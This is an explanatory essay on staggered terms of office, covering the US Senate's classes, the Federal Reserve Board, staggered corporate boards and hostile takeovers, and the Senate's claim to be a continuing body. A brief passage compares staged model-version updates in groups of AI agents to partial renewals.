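# Staggered terms and overlapping membership as devices for institutional continuity

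## What staggered terms are and what they are meant to preserve

Every two years, voters in the United States fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives but only about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate, because senators serve six-year terms that end on three different dates. At the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026), the whole House and 35 Senate seats were on the ballot. The other 65 senators kept their seats regardless of the results.

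Staggered terms are terms of office that end at different dates, so that only part of a body comes up for renewal at a time. The Senate, central banks, international courts and company boards have them. Supporters usually say that staggering gives an institution continuity. That word can mean several things, and staggering serves some of them better than others.

### Classes, renewals and vacancies

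The seats of a staggered body fall into classes, which are groups of seats whose terms end together. A partial renewal is the scheduled replacement or re-election of one class. If the classes are equal in size, terms last T years and a partial renewal comes every d years, the body has T/d classes and each renewal opens d/T of its seats. US senators serve six-year terms with a partial renewal every two years, so the Senate has three classes. The Board of Governors, which heads the US central bank, has seven members with fourteen-year terms. One term begins on 1 February of every even-numbered year, according to the Federal Reserve, so each seat is its own class.

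The number of classes varies widely. The French Senate has two large classes, while reformers propose nine single-seat classes for the US Supreme Court, whose justices now serve for life. The Rajya Sabha is the upper house of India's parliament, and the International Court of Justice is the United Nations court for disputes between states.

| Body | Seats | Term | Classes | Partial renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
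| US Senate | 100 | 6 years | 3 (33, 33 and 34 seats) | every 2 years |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 7 (one seat each) | every 2 years |
| French Senate | 348 | 6 years | 2 (about half the seats each) | every 3 years |
| Rajya Sabha | 245 | 6 years | 3 (about a third of the seats each) | every 2 years |
| International Court of Justice | 15 | 9 years | 3 (five seats each) | every 3 years |
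| Company board with three classes | varies, for example 9 | 3 years | 3 (three seats each on a board of 9) | every year |
| US Supreme Court, as proposed | 9 | 18 years | 9 (one seat each) | every 2 years |

Some staggered bodies have a less regular timetable. The Venice Commission's *Report on Bicameralism*, a comparison of second chambers by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, includes several. Brazilian voters fill 27 Senate seats, one third of the total, at one election and the other 54 at the next, four years later. Austria's Federal Council has no fixed classes. Each provincial parliament sends new members after its own election, and the provinces do not all vote at the same time, so the council changes piece by piece. The German Bundesrat, whose members come from the state governments, changes in much the same way.

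If all the members of a new body start terms of equal length on the same day, those terms will also end on the same day, so the founders must make some of the first terms shorter. According to the US Senate's *NewCongress faq*, the first senators drew lots in May 1789 for terms of two, four or six years. For the central bank, Congress instead had the president choose the lengths. Under the Banking Act of 1935, whose text the Federal Reserve publishes, he was to give the successors of sitting members terms of up to fourteen years, set so that no more than one would end in any two-year period.

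After that, deaths and resignations can still upset the timetable. The usual remedy is a seat-based term, under which someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. The statute on the Federal Reserve Board, in the text on GovInfo, has this rule, and so does the Czech constitution for senators. If a Federal Reserve governor resigns three years into a fourteen-year term, the successor serves the remaining eleven, and the seat opens again on the planned date. If the successor got a full fourteen years instead, the seat would open three years late, and after enough early departures several seats might open in the same year and none in others. The US Senate also follows this rule. Sherrod Brown, who won a special election in Ohio in November 2026, gets only the rest of the term that JD Vance won in 2022 and gave up to become vice president.

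A member's time in office can differ from the length of a term. The president may not reappoint a Federal Reserve governor who has served a full term but, as the Federal Reserve explains, may give a full fourteen years to someone who has only finished a predecessor's term. Senators can run for re-election as often as they like. The guaranteed carry-over is the share of seats that the rules leave untouched by a given number of partial renewals. The actual overlap is the share of members who stay on, counting re-elections, resignations, deaths and removals. The Senate class due in 2026 had 33 seats, so the rules guaranteed a carry-over of 67 per cent. Two resignations then put two more seats on the ballot. Incumbents kept 16 of the 35 seats, so the actual overlap was 81 per cent.

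No House members are guaranteed to carry over from one term to the next, but many return after every election. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) puts the Democrats' gain in the House at 42 of 435 seats, a large swing that still left most districts with the party they had before. Any estimate of how much experience staggering preserves in a chamber therefore has to account for what ordinary re-election would have kept anyway.

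### What continuity can mean

The most modest aim of staggered terms is to keep a body legally in existence. If some members always remain in office, the institution always has someone to act for it, and U.S. senators have even claimed that theirs is the same Senate that first met in 1789. But the Venice Commission describes several other ways to close the gap. In Italy, where voters replace both chambers at once, the outgoing members stay in office until voters have chosen new ones. Spain's Senate leaves a committee of senators on duty during a dissolution to guard its powers. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the mandate of the House of Peoples has often run out before the election of new delegates, and the old house has carried on under a "technical mandate". Nobody can dissolve Mexico's Senate, yet all its seats come up for election together every six years. If unbroken legal existence were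 the only aim, a short clause about outgoing members would be enough.

Knowledge and norms are harder to keep. Members who have served for some years know why the body made past decisions, which bargains are still open and how people behave where there are no written rules. When only some seats are renewed at a time, some of these members remain alongside the newcomers. This doesn't ensure that they teach or that the newcomers listen, and it may add little where members stay for a long time anyway. Canadian senators, for example, can keep their seats until the age of 75 and serve about eleven years on average, although their chamber has no staggered classes.

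Another aim of staggered terms is to slow a change of majority, which affects the body's decisions and not only how much its members know. This restrains whoever fills the seats, such as a president, an electorate or the shareholders. The Federal Reserve says its long terms and staggered appointments are meant to help insulate the Board from day-to-day political pressure. A new president has to wait for most of the seats to become vacant, unless the law lets him dismiss the governors sooner. A bidder who has bought most of a company's shares faces the same obstacle when only one class of directors stands at the next annual meeting. James Madison gave a reason to accept such delays in Federalist No. 62, which the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 16* quotes. He argued for a stable Senate because "a continual change, even of good measures, is inconsistent with every rule of prudence".

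An institution can achieve one of these aims and miss another. Republicans went into the 2026 election with 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 47. The Democrats took nine Republican seats and, as KSL reported, will have a 56–44 majority when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The Senate's legal existence was never in doubt and four fifths of its members stayed, but a single partial renewal was enough to change which party held the majority.

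Staggered terms can also have an aim directly opposed to stability, which is regular turnover in office. Revolutionary Americans called this "rotation" and saw it as a way to stop a few people from settling into power. Wirls (2015), in *Staggered Terms for the US Senate*, argues that the framers staggered Senate terms for the sake of rotation. On his account, the delegates to the Constitutional Convention had to win over opponents of an insulated Senate, and they offered frequent partial renewal as a counterweight to the long individual term. If he is right, staggering was meant to reduce the Senate's insulation from the public, whereas the usual account holds that staggered elections and six-year terms both served to increase it.

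Whether staggering slows change or speeds it up depends on the alternative. A chamber with staggered six-year terms changes more slowly than one that voters replace entirely every two years. But it is more exposed to voters than a chamber whose six-year terms all end together, because they fill some of its seats every two years instead of all of them every six. Much of the disagreement about what staggering is for comes from people who have different comparisons in mind and don't mention them. A reformer who wants to replace life tenure with staggered terms is asking for more turnover, while one who wants to stagger a board that shareholders now elect every year is asking for less.

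### A common device with little research behind it

*Staggered Political Institutions* (Willumsen and Goetz, 2015) reviewed the research on staggering and found little of it. The existing work tended to associate staggered membership with longer time horizons and stable policy, but Willumsen and Goetz doubted the association. Members of a staggered chamber do not all face re-election at once, which should leave some of them free to think further ahead. But the chamber also holds elections more often, and each may set off its own round of pre-election behaviour, so staggering could increase the number of political cycles. In the same year, Wirls noted that almost nobody had studied the origins of the Senate's staggered terms, though writers had been repeating the conventional explanation for nearly ninety years. *How does staggered membership renewal affect parliamentary behaviour?* (Willumsen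 and Goetz, 2019) still described staggering as "widespread in upper chambers, yet little understood".

*Staggered membership renewal and differential time horizons in second chambers*, the final report of a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), counts more than twenty democracies with staggered upper chambers and sets out the usual reasoning behind the device. On this view, members who are years away from an election can plan for the long term. They also have no reason to spend public money on winning votes, so they should restrain colleagues who do. The researchers tested this with long-term data from the upper chambers of Australia, France, Germany and Japan, comparing how active members were with the time left until their own election and until those of their colleagues. Staggering had at best no effect and at worst the opposite of the intended one. Members tended to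 become more active as their own election approached, and also when only their colleagues faced one.

This evidence counts against the specific claim that staggering lengthens elected politicians' time horizons. It comes from four parliamentary chambers and relies on measures of activity, but a busier senator is not necessarily more short-sighted. It has little bearing on whether a body keeps its knowledge or how fast its majority can change, and it may not apply to courts and central banks, whose members do not campaign for their seats. Still, people credit staggered terms with stability much more confidently than the evidence warrants.

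### The same choice in a group of AI agents

People who run groups of AI systems now face a similar choice. An AI agent is a language model running with instructions, tools and usually a memory to carry out tasks, and several agents that work or decide together over time make up an AI collective. Each agent runs on a model version, which is a fixed set of trained weights (the numbers a model acquires in training that govern how it responds). Many agents can run on the same version, and agents that share a version are copies of one another, even if their instructions and memories differ. When a developer releases a new version, the operator of a collective can move every agent to it at once, which resembles an election for the whole House, or make a staged update, moving a few agents at a time so that some still run on the old version until the last step. The question is whether the agents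 that stay behind for a while would keep the group's aims and working habits steady, as long-serving members are supposed to do in human institutions, and whether holding some back makes any difference if they were all copies of one another to begin with.

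## How staggering delays a change of majority

Suppose the appointing power of a staggered body, meaning the person or group that fills its seats, wants to replace every member. It might be a new president, a changed electorate or a new majority of shareholders. If it cannot remove members before their terms end, and nobody leaves early, the time it needs to fill a majority of the seats depends on the length of a term and the number of classes.

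### The arithmetic

In a body with k classes of equal size and terms of T years, one class comes up for renewal every T/k years. After m renewals, the rules guarantee that at least a fraction 1 − m/k of the original members remain. A body with three classes therefore keeps at least two thirds of its members through one renewal and one third through two, but the rules do not guarantee that any remain after the third.

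The appointing power will have filled a majority of the seats after m renewals, where m is the smallest whole number greater than k/2. Renewals are T/k years apart, so this happens (m − 1)T/k years after the first one. For the Federal Reserve Board, T is 14 and k is 7, so renewals are two years apart and m is 4. The fourth renewal comes six years after the first.

| Body | Term (T) | Classes (k) | Renewals needed (m) | First renewal to majority | Total wait |
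|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board with three classes | 3 years | 3 | 2 | 1 year | 1 to 2 years |
| US Senate | 6 years | 3 | 2 | 2 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Federal Reserve Board | 14 years | 7 | 4 | 6 years | 6 to 8 years |
| Nine-seat court, as proposed | 18 years | 9 | 5 | 8 years | 8 to 10 years |

The total wait includes the time before the first renewal, which ranges from zero to T/k years. For a new president, the first Federal Reserve seat always opens after about a year, because the Fed's terms begin in even-numbered years and presidents take office in odd-numbered ones. The fourth of the seven seats opens about seven years in. A president can therefore fill only two seats as terms expire during a first term, and needs a second term to reach four.

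For terms of the same length, staggering generally does not lengthen the average wait for a new majority. If all the terms end on one day, an appointing power that arrives at a random moment waits between zero and T years, or T/2 on average. If the terms are staggered in an odd number of classes, k, a majority requires m = (k + 1)/2 of them, so the wait runs from T/2 − T/(2k) to T/2 + T/(2k), and the average is still T/2. If all nine justices left a court together every eighteen years, a new president would wait nine years on average for a majority, the same as under the proposed staggered court. But a few presidents would get all nine seats at once and most would get none. The delay comes from the length of the term, and staggering makes it similar for every appointing power, whenever it arrives.

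With an even number of classes, the average wait is a little longer. Each French Senate election fills only about half the seats, so a completely new majority may need two elections, which takes three to six years. Unequal classes can remove the minimum wait, as in Brazil, where every second election fills two thirds of the Senate.

These figures also assume that the appointing power starts with no allies on the body, but it usually has some. The Democrats already held 47 Senate seats before the 2026 election, which is why one partial renewal was enough for them. On a court where the president's allies are outnumbered five to four, the timing depends on whose terms end first. The majority can change at the first renewal if the next term to end belongs to one of the five, but it has to wait for the fifth if the four allies' terms all end first, because the first four appointments then only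 replace allies. The formula therefore gives the longest time the change can take after the first renewal, provided that the appointing power wins every seat and its appointees vote as it hoped.

### Creating the classes

The framers of the US Constitution approved a seven-year Senate term on 12 June 1787 but later dropped it because, according to the Heritage Foundation, seven years was impractical to divide. Other proposals were for nine-year terms in three classes or four-year terms in four. By the formula above, a new majority would have arrived three years after the first renewal under the nine-year plan and two years after it under the four-year plan, the same as under the six-year term that the delegates chose on 26 June.

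Only 20 of the 26 senators had assembled when the first Senate drew lots for terms on 15 May 1789. Seven drew two-year terms, seven drew four-year terms and six drew six-year terms. Two senators from the same state could not be in the same class, and later arrivals drew lots in a way that kept the classes nearly equal in size.

Assigning the first terms by lottery keeps anyone from deciding who gets a short one. Congress gave up that safeguard for the Federal Reserve Board in 1935. A president who sets the first terms can give the long ones to allies. How the first terms are assigned has no effect on the schedule once it is running, but it can affect who controls the body in its first years.

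### What early departures do to the schedule

Over a long period, the average number of vacancies per year equals the number of seats divided by the average time members stay. Seven members who each serve fourteen years produce one vacancy every two years. If they stay seven years on average, they produce one a year, and the fourth vacancy comes about three years after the first instead of six. The guaranteed carry-over is the same, because no rule forced the earlier departures, but the protection it was meant to give lasts half as long.

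Early departures also make vacancies irregular. Suppose that members of a seven-seat board left at random, at the same average rate of one every two years. A four-year presidency would still bring two vacancies on average, but the number would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. About 14 per cent of presidents would get no vacancies, and another 14 per cent would get four or more, usually enough for a majority. Members can also choose when to leave. A member who resigns while an ally is president lets that ally choose the successor.

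Seat-based terms prevent an early departure from changing the schedule of later vacancies. For example, a seven-seat board might have one seat due to open every two years from 2026 to 2038, and two members might resign in 2030 from the seats due in 2034 and 2036. Under seat-based terms, their successors leave in 2034 and 2036, as originally scheduled. If the successors instead receive fresh fourteen-year terms, both stay until 2044, as does the member who took the seat that opened on schedule in 2030. No seat is then due to open between 2032 and 2038, and three of the seven open at once in 2044. The rules do not separate those three seats again, though another resignation may do so, or may add a fourth seat to the cluster.

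Even when a replacement serves only the remainder of a seat's fixed term, an early vacancy lets the appointing power fill that seat sooner than planned. If the remainder is short, the appointing power may soon fill the seat again.

The Senate also needs a way to handle empty seats. The original Constitution had state legislatures elect a replacement for the rest of a senator's term, but it let governors make temporary appointments when the legislature was not in session. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that legislatures chose most governors, so their appointees would be a step further from the voters, and that legislatures met every year anyway. Edmund Randolph of Virginia replied that even short vacancies could matter in so small a chamber, and Wilson lost by eight states to one. The Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 had voters elect senators and, the Heritage Foundation notes, allowed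 state legislatures to deny governors the power to appoint. Where governors have that power, one from the opposing party can shift the balance of the Senate before any election.

### A floor under turnover

The guaranteed carry-over is only a minimum. Most large American companies now elect every director every year so, like the House of Representatives, they guarantee no carry-over. But The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) reports that only 8.6 per cent of directors in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US listed companies, were newly elected. More than nine in ten had served before, well above the two thirds that a three-class board guarantees. About half the companies added no directors in 2025. Even in 2022, the recent peak for turnover, newcomers made up only 13.3 per cent. *S&P 500 Board Practices Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2025)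 reports that the average independent director of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has served 7.8 years.

Directors last this long mainly because the board nominates its own members and usually nobody runs against them. *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority* (Rourke, Wenger and Wendt, 2026) covers 22,635 director elections from the first half of 2025. Only 72 directors failed to win majority support, and only seven of those resigned. Many US companies use plurality voting, under which an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote.

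Staggering makes little difference to who sits on a board in an ordinary year, but it matters when somebody wants to replace all the directors at once. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002) use this point to challenge the usual defence of staggering, that it guarantees continuity. They argue that experienced directors are valuable when newcomers want to learn from them, but that old and new directors are unlikely to work as a team after a hostile takeover. Staggering therefore guarantees continuity when it is least useful. For ordinary years, they suggest a simple policy of nominating at least two thirds of the candidates from among the sitting directors.

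That argument works well for companies, where a new owner can normally expect to choose the board. It is weaker for a legislature or a court, whose members expect to disagree and where the guarantee may be meant to keep some of the new majority's opponents in office.

### Why a hostile bidder has to win twice

Researchers have also studied company boards to measure the effects of this delay. In a hostile takeover, a bidder tries to acquire a company against its directors' wishes. A device called a poison pill usually prevents the bidder from bypassing the board and buying the shares directly from shareholders. Once the bidder's stake passes a set level, the pill lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a steep discount, which makes the takeover far too expensive. The directors can cancel the pill, so the bidder has to get a majority of its own candidates onto the board.

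On a board with three classes, a bidder can win at most a third of the seats at one annual meeting, so it has to win again a year later to gain a majority. Bebchuk and colleagues calculated the delay for a bidder with unlimited patience and the support of every shareholder. If bids come at random times of the year, the wait is between one and two years and averages a year and a half. For a board whose directors all stand for election every year, the average is six months.

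Bebchuk and colleagues also compared the staggered board with a hypothetical one that shareholders elect all at once every three years. The average delay is a year and a half for both, but with the hypothetical board it ranges from nothing to three years. They think the staggered board is the stronger defence, because a bidder facing the hypothetical board might arrive just before an election, while a bidder facing three classes always loses at least a year. Staggering does reduce the longest wait from three years to two, but this helps bidders little, since few can wait even two years.

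Staggering delays a change of majority only if bidders can't get around it. Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" if shareholders cannot abolish the classes without the board's consent, dismiss directors without cause, or add seats and fill them. If shareholders can do any of these things, a bidder may be able to take control at a single meeting.

Having to win two elections is also harder than waiting the same time for one, because the bidder has to set its price earlier. Shareholders are reluctant to vote for a bidder's candidates without a firm offer for their shares, so the bidder has to name a price before the first meeting and keep to it for a year. Bebchuk and colleagues give the example of a company worth $100 a share, which in a year will be worth either $130 or $70, with equal probability. Under the bidder's management it would be worth 20 per cent more in either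 case. The bidder offers $110. If the company does well, the shareholders reject the offer because their shares are now worth $130. If it does badly, they accept, and the bidder pays $110 for shares worth $84 to it, so the offer succeeds only when the bidder loses money on it. With a single election at the end of the year, the bidder could see how the company had done before naming a price, and could make an offer that suited both sides in either case.

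Two takeover bids from the 1990s show the difference a staggered board can make. In June 1995 IBM offered $60 a share for the software company Lotus and asked Lotus shareholders to replace all six directors by written consent, without waiting for a meeting. Lotus agreed to a sale at $64 within a week. In August 1996 U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share, almost 70 per cent above the market price, for Circon, a medical equipment company with an effective staggered board. U.S. Surgical waited more than a year for its first election and won two seats. Before the second election, Tyco bought U.S. Surgical, and the bid lapsed because Tyco did not make hostile acquisitions. Circon later sold itself to another company for 17 per cent less than the original offer.

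### Airgas and the length of a year

A bidder that must win elections at two annual meetings may try to bring the second one forward. Air Products tried this in its bid for Airgas, which had nine directors in three classes. At the annual meeting on 15 September 2010, it won all three seats on the ballot, as Duane Morris' *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Ruling on Term-Lengths for Directors* (2010) recounts. Shareholders also adopted a bylaw at that meeting that moved future annual meetings from August to January. The next class of directors would have faced election four months later, and Air Products could have held six of the nine seats by early 2011.

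Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw in October. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) pointed out that this decision would have let a majority of the board turn over in four months. The state's Supreme Court reversed it on 23 November. Under the charter, as quoted in Potter Anderson's *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, directors' terms ended at the annual meeting "in the third year following the year of their election". The judges accepted that a three-year term need not be mathematically exact, but they held that a gap of four months was not "annual" on any reading. They also held that cutting the terms so short was a "de facto removal" of the directors, a phrase highlighted by another firm, Bayard (2010).

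The bylaw would have shortened the first interval, T/k in the formula, from twelve months to four without changing the number of classes or dismissing anyone. If the appointing power can change election dates, it can get around a rule against dismissal, so a staggered body needs fixed dates as well as separate classes.

### What happened to 92 hostile bids

Bebchuk and colleagues studied 92 hostile bids for US companies from 1996 to 2000. They read each target's charter and bylaws and found that 45 of the targets had an effective staggered board. No bidder won control of any of those 45 boards through elections, and only one contest, for Circon, reached a first vote.

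| Outcome nine months after the bid | Effective staggered board (45 targets) | Other targets (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Target stayed independent | 60% | 34% |
| First bidder bought it | 16% | 32% |
| Another company bought it | 24% | 34% |

After thirty months, 47 per cent of the takeover targets with effective staggered boards were still independent, against 23 per cent of the rest. If staggered boards made no difference, a gap as large as this would turn up by chance in only about one in a hundred samples of this size. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the deal and the target's other defences.

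Companies with staggered boards might have been harder to buy for other reasons. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that shareholders almost stopped approving new staggered boards around 1990, so most of these companies had adopted theirs many years before the bids. They add that some bidders probably never tried to buy a company with a staggered board. The sample leaves those cases out, so the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

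The study gives good evidence that staggering blocks hostile takeovers, but only suggestive evidence of what this cost shareholders. Shareholders earned about 55 per cent over nine months when the company was sold and 18 per cent when it stayed independent. Companies with staggered boards were sold less often and did not get significantly higher prices when they were, so their shareholders lost out. These companies were about 26 percentage points more likely to stay independent, which lowered returns by about 36 points when it happened. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 9 points, the basis for the paper's headline estimate that effective staggered boards cut returns by 8 to 10 per cent. But a direct test of the overall effect gave a loss of 8 points with a standard error of 10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

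Replying to the study in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, Gordon asked sarcastically whether anyone should be shocked that takeover defences work. His question is fair, and so is the one in his title, which is much harder to answer.

### The dispute over firm value

A board that blocks a good offer costs its shareholders money. But most companies never receive a hostile bid, and staggering may affect how managers run those companies too. Protected managers could invest in research that takes years to become profitable, or they could become complacent. A staggered board might therefore lower returns during a takeover and still raise the value of the average company that has one.

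For years most researchers thought staggered boards did not benefit companies. Companies with staggered boards tended to have lower market values, and many took this as a sign that the boards protected bad managers. Cremers, Litov and Sepe reached the opposite conclusion in a 2017 article. Their summary of the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016), describes a sample from 1978 to 2015. They tracked companies' values over time and found that they rose significantly after the companies adopted staggered boards. They concluded that investors should not demand annual elections at every company.

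Both results can be accurate without showing that staggering changed companies' value, because companies choose whether to stagger their boards. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* explains that, in the older research, staggering may lower a company's value, or companies with low values may simply be more likely to have staggered boards. Cremers and his colleagues face the reverse problem. If companies adopt staggered boards when they have promising long-term projects, those projects may explain a later rise in value.

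Age may explain part of the disagreement. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked almost all US public companies from 1991 to 2020. It found that in the 1990s and 2000s, companies that had recently gone public were worth more with a staggered board, while older ones were worth less. A young company may have research projects that outsiders find hard to judge, so it benefits from protection against a cheap bid. An older company has less to protect, and there is more risk that its managers are only protecting themselves. The pattern disappeared in the 2010s, when more companies dropped staggered boards as they matured. Guernsey and colleagues warn that their design can't establish causes, but their account fits both sides' findings better than a single verdict for all companies does.

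### How common staggered boards are now

Staggered boards have become less common among large companies but more common among smaller ones. Guernsey and colleagues found that between the early 1990s and 2020, the share of companies with a staggered board fell from 60 to 12 per cent in the S&P 500 and from 58 to 31 per cent in the wider S&P 1500. Among companies outside the S&P 1500, it rose from 42 to 52 per cent.

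Large companies moved away from staggered boards after a long campaign. Shareholders usually can't remove a staggered board from a company's charter without the directors' agreement, and for years directors ignored votes to do so. In the late 1990s, a proposal to abolish Bausch & Lomb's staggered board won 62 per cent support, but the directors kept it, according to Bebchuk and colleagues. The number of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell sharply later, while a Harvard Law School project was pressing many of these companies to switch to annual elections.

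Governance Intelligence's *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of the 225 US companies surveyed by the law firm Cooley had a staggered board immediately after going public. Of those still listed, 80 per cent had kept it.

Investors are again pushing harder against staggered boards. In the first four months of 2025, 22 US companies faced demands to abolish theirs, up from eight in the same months of 2024 (Roughneen 2025, *Investors ramp up board declassification efforts as governance returns to forefront*). Rourke and colleagues (March 2026) counted 36 per cent more proposed amendments to repeal staggered boards in the 2025 season than in the one before.

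## The United States Senate and the idea of a continuing body

Companies usually stagger their boards to delay a change of control. In the US Senate, staggered terms also support the legal claim that the Senate is a continuing body, which has existed without a break since 1789 and whose rules never lapse. Senators and judges have made this claim because two thirds of the seats carry over from one Congress (the two-year period between House elections) to the next. But the people who created the staggered classes mostly defended them as a way to bring in new members.

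### Three classes, borrowed from the states

Several states already had staggered chambers. According to the U.S. Senate's *Two Senators per State*, Delaware's upper house had nine members with three-year terms, and three seats came up for election each year. New York and Virginia senators served four-year terms and were divided into four classes, with one class elected each year. Maryland's senators had the longest terms, at five years, and delegates to the Constitutional Convention who wanted a stable Senate often cited them. But Maryland replaced its whole senate at once instead of staggering the terms.

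The delegates settled the matter on 26 June 1787. Alderfer, in *CC Day 28*, reprints James Madison's notes of the debate. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts moved for a six-year term, with a third of the senators leaving every second year. George Read of Delaware preferred life terms but moved for nine years because this allowed "a very convenient rotation" every three years. Madison supported the nine-year term in a long speech on stability. He wanted senators to have time to learn the public business and to be able to resist sudden popular passions. His argument rested on the length of the term, and he did not mention the classes. Roger Sherman replied that Connecticut had held frequent elections for more than 130 years and had been very stable.

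James Wilson did discuss the classes, in answer to the fear that a body with long terms would extend its power until its members held their seats for life and then passed them to their heirs. If a third of the senators left every three years, he said, there would always be three groups with different amounts of time left to serve, and they would find it harder to conspire because they would act from "different views, and different impulses".

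The nine-year plan lost by eight states to three, and the six-year plan passed by seven to four. Both included three classes, so the votes show which term length the delegates preferred but not how much they cared about staggering.

### Rotation or permanence

The debates over ratifying the Constitution mostly support Wirls's view that the framers intended staggered terms as a form of rotation and that only later generations saw them as a source of permanence. In Massachusetts, where critics said six years was too long, Fisher Ames called the departure of a third of the senators every two years "a very effectual check" on the Senate's power. He expected newcomers, fresh from their states, to watch colleagues whose terms were about to end. Rufus King pointed out that the first senators would serve two, four or six years, an average of only four. The University of Chicago Press' *Debate in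 Massachusetts Ratifying Convention* also records Dr. Taylor's reply that every later senator would serve the full six years and that the plan offered only "a shadow of rotation".

Both sides therefore judged the classes by how much turnover they would produce. The same happened in New York, where opponents proposed to bar senators from serving more than six years in any twelve and to let state legislatures recall them. Alexander Hamilton replied that every republic needed "some permanent body" to restrain a popular assembly. But in the University of Chicago Press' *Debate in New York Ratifying Convention*, he bases his case for permanence on the six-year term and the Senate's small size. He brought up the classes to reassure his opponents that a third of the members would leave every two years and that within six years "the whole body will be changed".

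Federalist Nos. 62 and 63, usually attributed to Madison, are the best-known defence of the Senate as a source of stability, and they too rely on senators' long terms. In No. 62 Madison complained that each state election replaced about half the representatives, and said that such rapid change made a stable institution necessary. In No. 63 he mentioned the regular change of senators, but as a safeguard against the Senate itself. He argued that senators who wanted to set up a tyranny would also have to corrupt the state legislatures, because otherwise the new members they sent would renew the whole body.

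Some of the founders did connect overlapping terms with continuity. In Federalist No. 59, Hamilton wrote that the Senate would survive if a few state legislatures, which then chose the senators, temporarily refused to fill their seats, because only a third of the seats came open at a time. Wilson told the Convention that long terms "with a rotation" would win the confidence of foreign governments. John Lansing, defending the New York amendment, asked whether new senators could not learn what they needed from those who remained. These passages are compatible with Wirls's claim, which is only that rotation was the main purpose.

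Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote an influential commentary on the Constitution in 1833, thought both that the classes would prevent senators from permanently combining for "sinister purposes" and that they made the Senate the federal government's only continuing body. By 1841 Senator James Buchanan was using the second idea without the first. He said "there could be no new Senate", because the existing one was the same body that had assembled in 1789.

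### A brother's subpoena

The Supreme Court endorsed the idea in 1927. A Senate committee was investigating how Harry Daugherty had run the Justice Department as attorney general, and it summoned his brother Mally as a witness. Mally refused to come, a Senate officer named McGrain arrested him, and a lower court set him free. The Congress that had created the committee ended in March 1925, before the Supreme Court decided the case, so the justices also had to consider whether there was still anything to rule on.

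In *McGrain v. Daugherty*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the case was not moot even though the Congress that began the investigation had ended. The Court accepted that a House committee might lose its authority when a Congress ended, but said this could not be true of the Senate, "a continuing body" with two thirds of its members "always continuing into the next Congress". The Senate could revive its investigating committee by a simple motion, with all its original powers, including the power to question Daugherty.

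The decision was about committees and witnesses and did not mention the rules of debate, where senators have since used the idea most.

### Rules that carry over

When a new Congress begins, the House elects a Speaker and adopts its rules by majority vote. The Senate adopted a short set of rules in April 1789, ten days after it first had a quorum, and has not started over since. The article *Filibuster reform made simple* concludes that the Senate is a continuing body for some purposes but not for others. It points out that when a new Congress began in January 2013, Harry Reid remained Senate majority leader without a new vote, but a $60 billion relief package for Superstorm Sandy that the Senate had passed in December expired and had to be passed again.

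The dispute matters most for the filibuster, a minority's power to block a bill by refusing to let debate end. *Burying the “Continuing Body” Theory of the Senate* (Bruhl, 2010) explains how the idea of a continuing body protects the filibuster. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. A simple majority can amend the Senate's rules, but a minority can filibuster the amendment, and ending that debate takes two thirds of the senators voting. A majority could try to avoid this obstacle by adopting new rules at the start of a Congress, as the House does. But under Rule V, which the Senate adopted in 1959, the old rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them by the procedure those rules set out.

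Critics consider this circular, because Rule V can block a new Senate only if it already binds that Senate. A legislature normally cannot bind its successors. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, gives the example of a statute that names a town as the state's "permanent capital". A later legislature can still move the capital. Defenders of Rule V answer that there has only ever been one Senate, so no earlier Senate is binding a later one.

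### Bruhl's objection and the best reply

Bruhl accepts that people can call the Senate a continuing body, but he objects that the label doesn't explain why anything follows from it. Overlapping terms are a fact about when senators leave office, and it takes a further argument to conclude that 51 senators may not change a rule that earlier senators made. He distinguishes "mere continuity", in which the rules stay in force until someone changes them, from "entrenched continuity", in which they are also protected against change. On his reading, the early Senate had mere continuity and never settled whether its rules were also entrenched.

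The fullest reply, Point of Order's *Professor Bruhl and Senate Continuity* (2012), points to the Senate's unbroken practice. Senators had affirmed its continuity many times before 1917, when Thomas Walsh of Montana argued that a majority could adopt new rules at the start of each Congress. Bruhl cites no earlier senator who denied the Senate's continuity. Even some senators who wanted the same reforms as Walsh rejected his argument. Warren Harding, the future president, said he would not "enter into a state of chaos" to get them.

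Denying continuity would also have awkward consequences. Point of Order's *The Radical Implications of Rejecting the Senate’s Continuity* (2011) notes that if the rules had expired with each Congress, the Senate would have spent most of its history acting under rules it had never validly adopted. Such rules governed the trial in which it had just removed a federal judge, Thomas Porteous. Bruhl suggests a weaker version of the denial, in which the old rules continue until the new Congress decides whether to keep them. Point of Order objects that the Senate never made that decision, because senators believed the rules bound them whether or not a majority still wanted them.

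Reformers who want a vote on the rules on the first day of a Congress face a further problem, which Senator Sam Ervin raised in 1967. If the Constitution forbids rules that bind a majority, it forbids them every day, not only on the first. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has argued in testimony that the rules would be unconstitutional if a majority could not change them at the start of a Congress, but Ervin's point makes it hard to limit that argument to the start.

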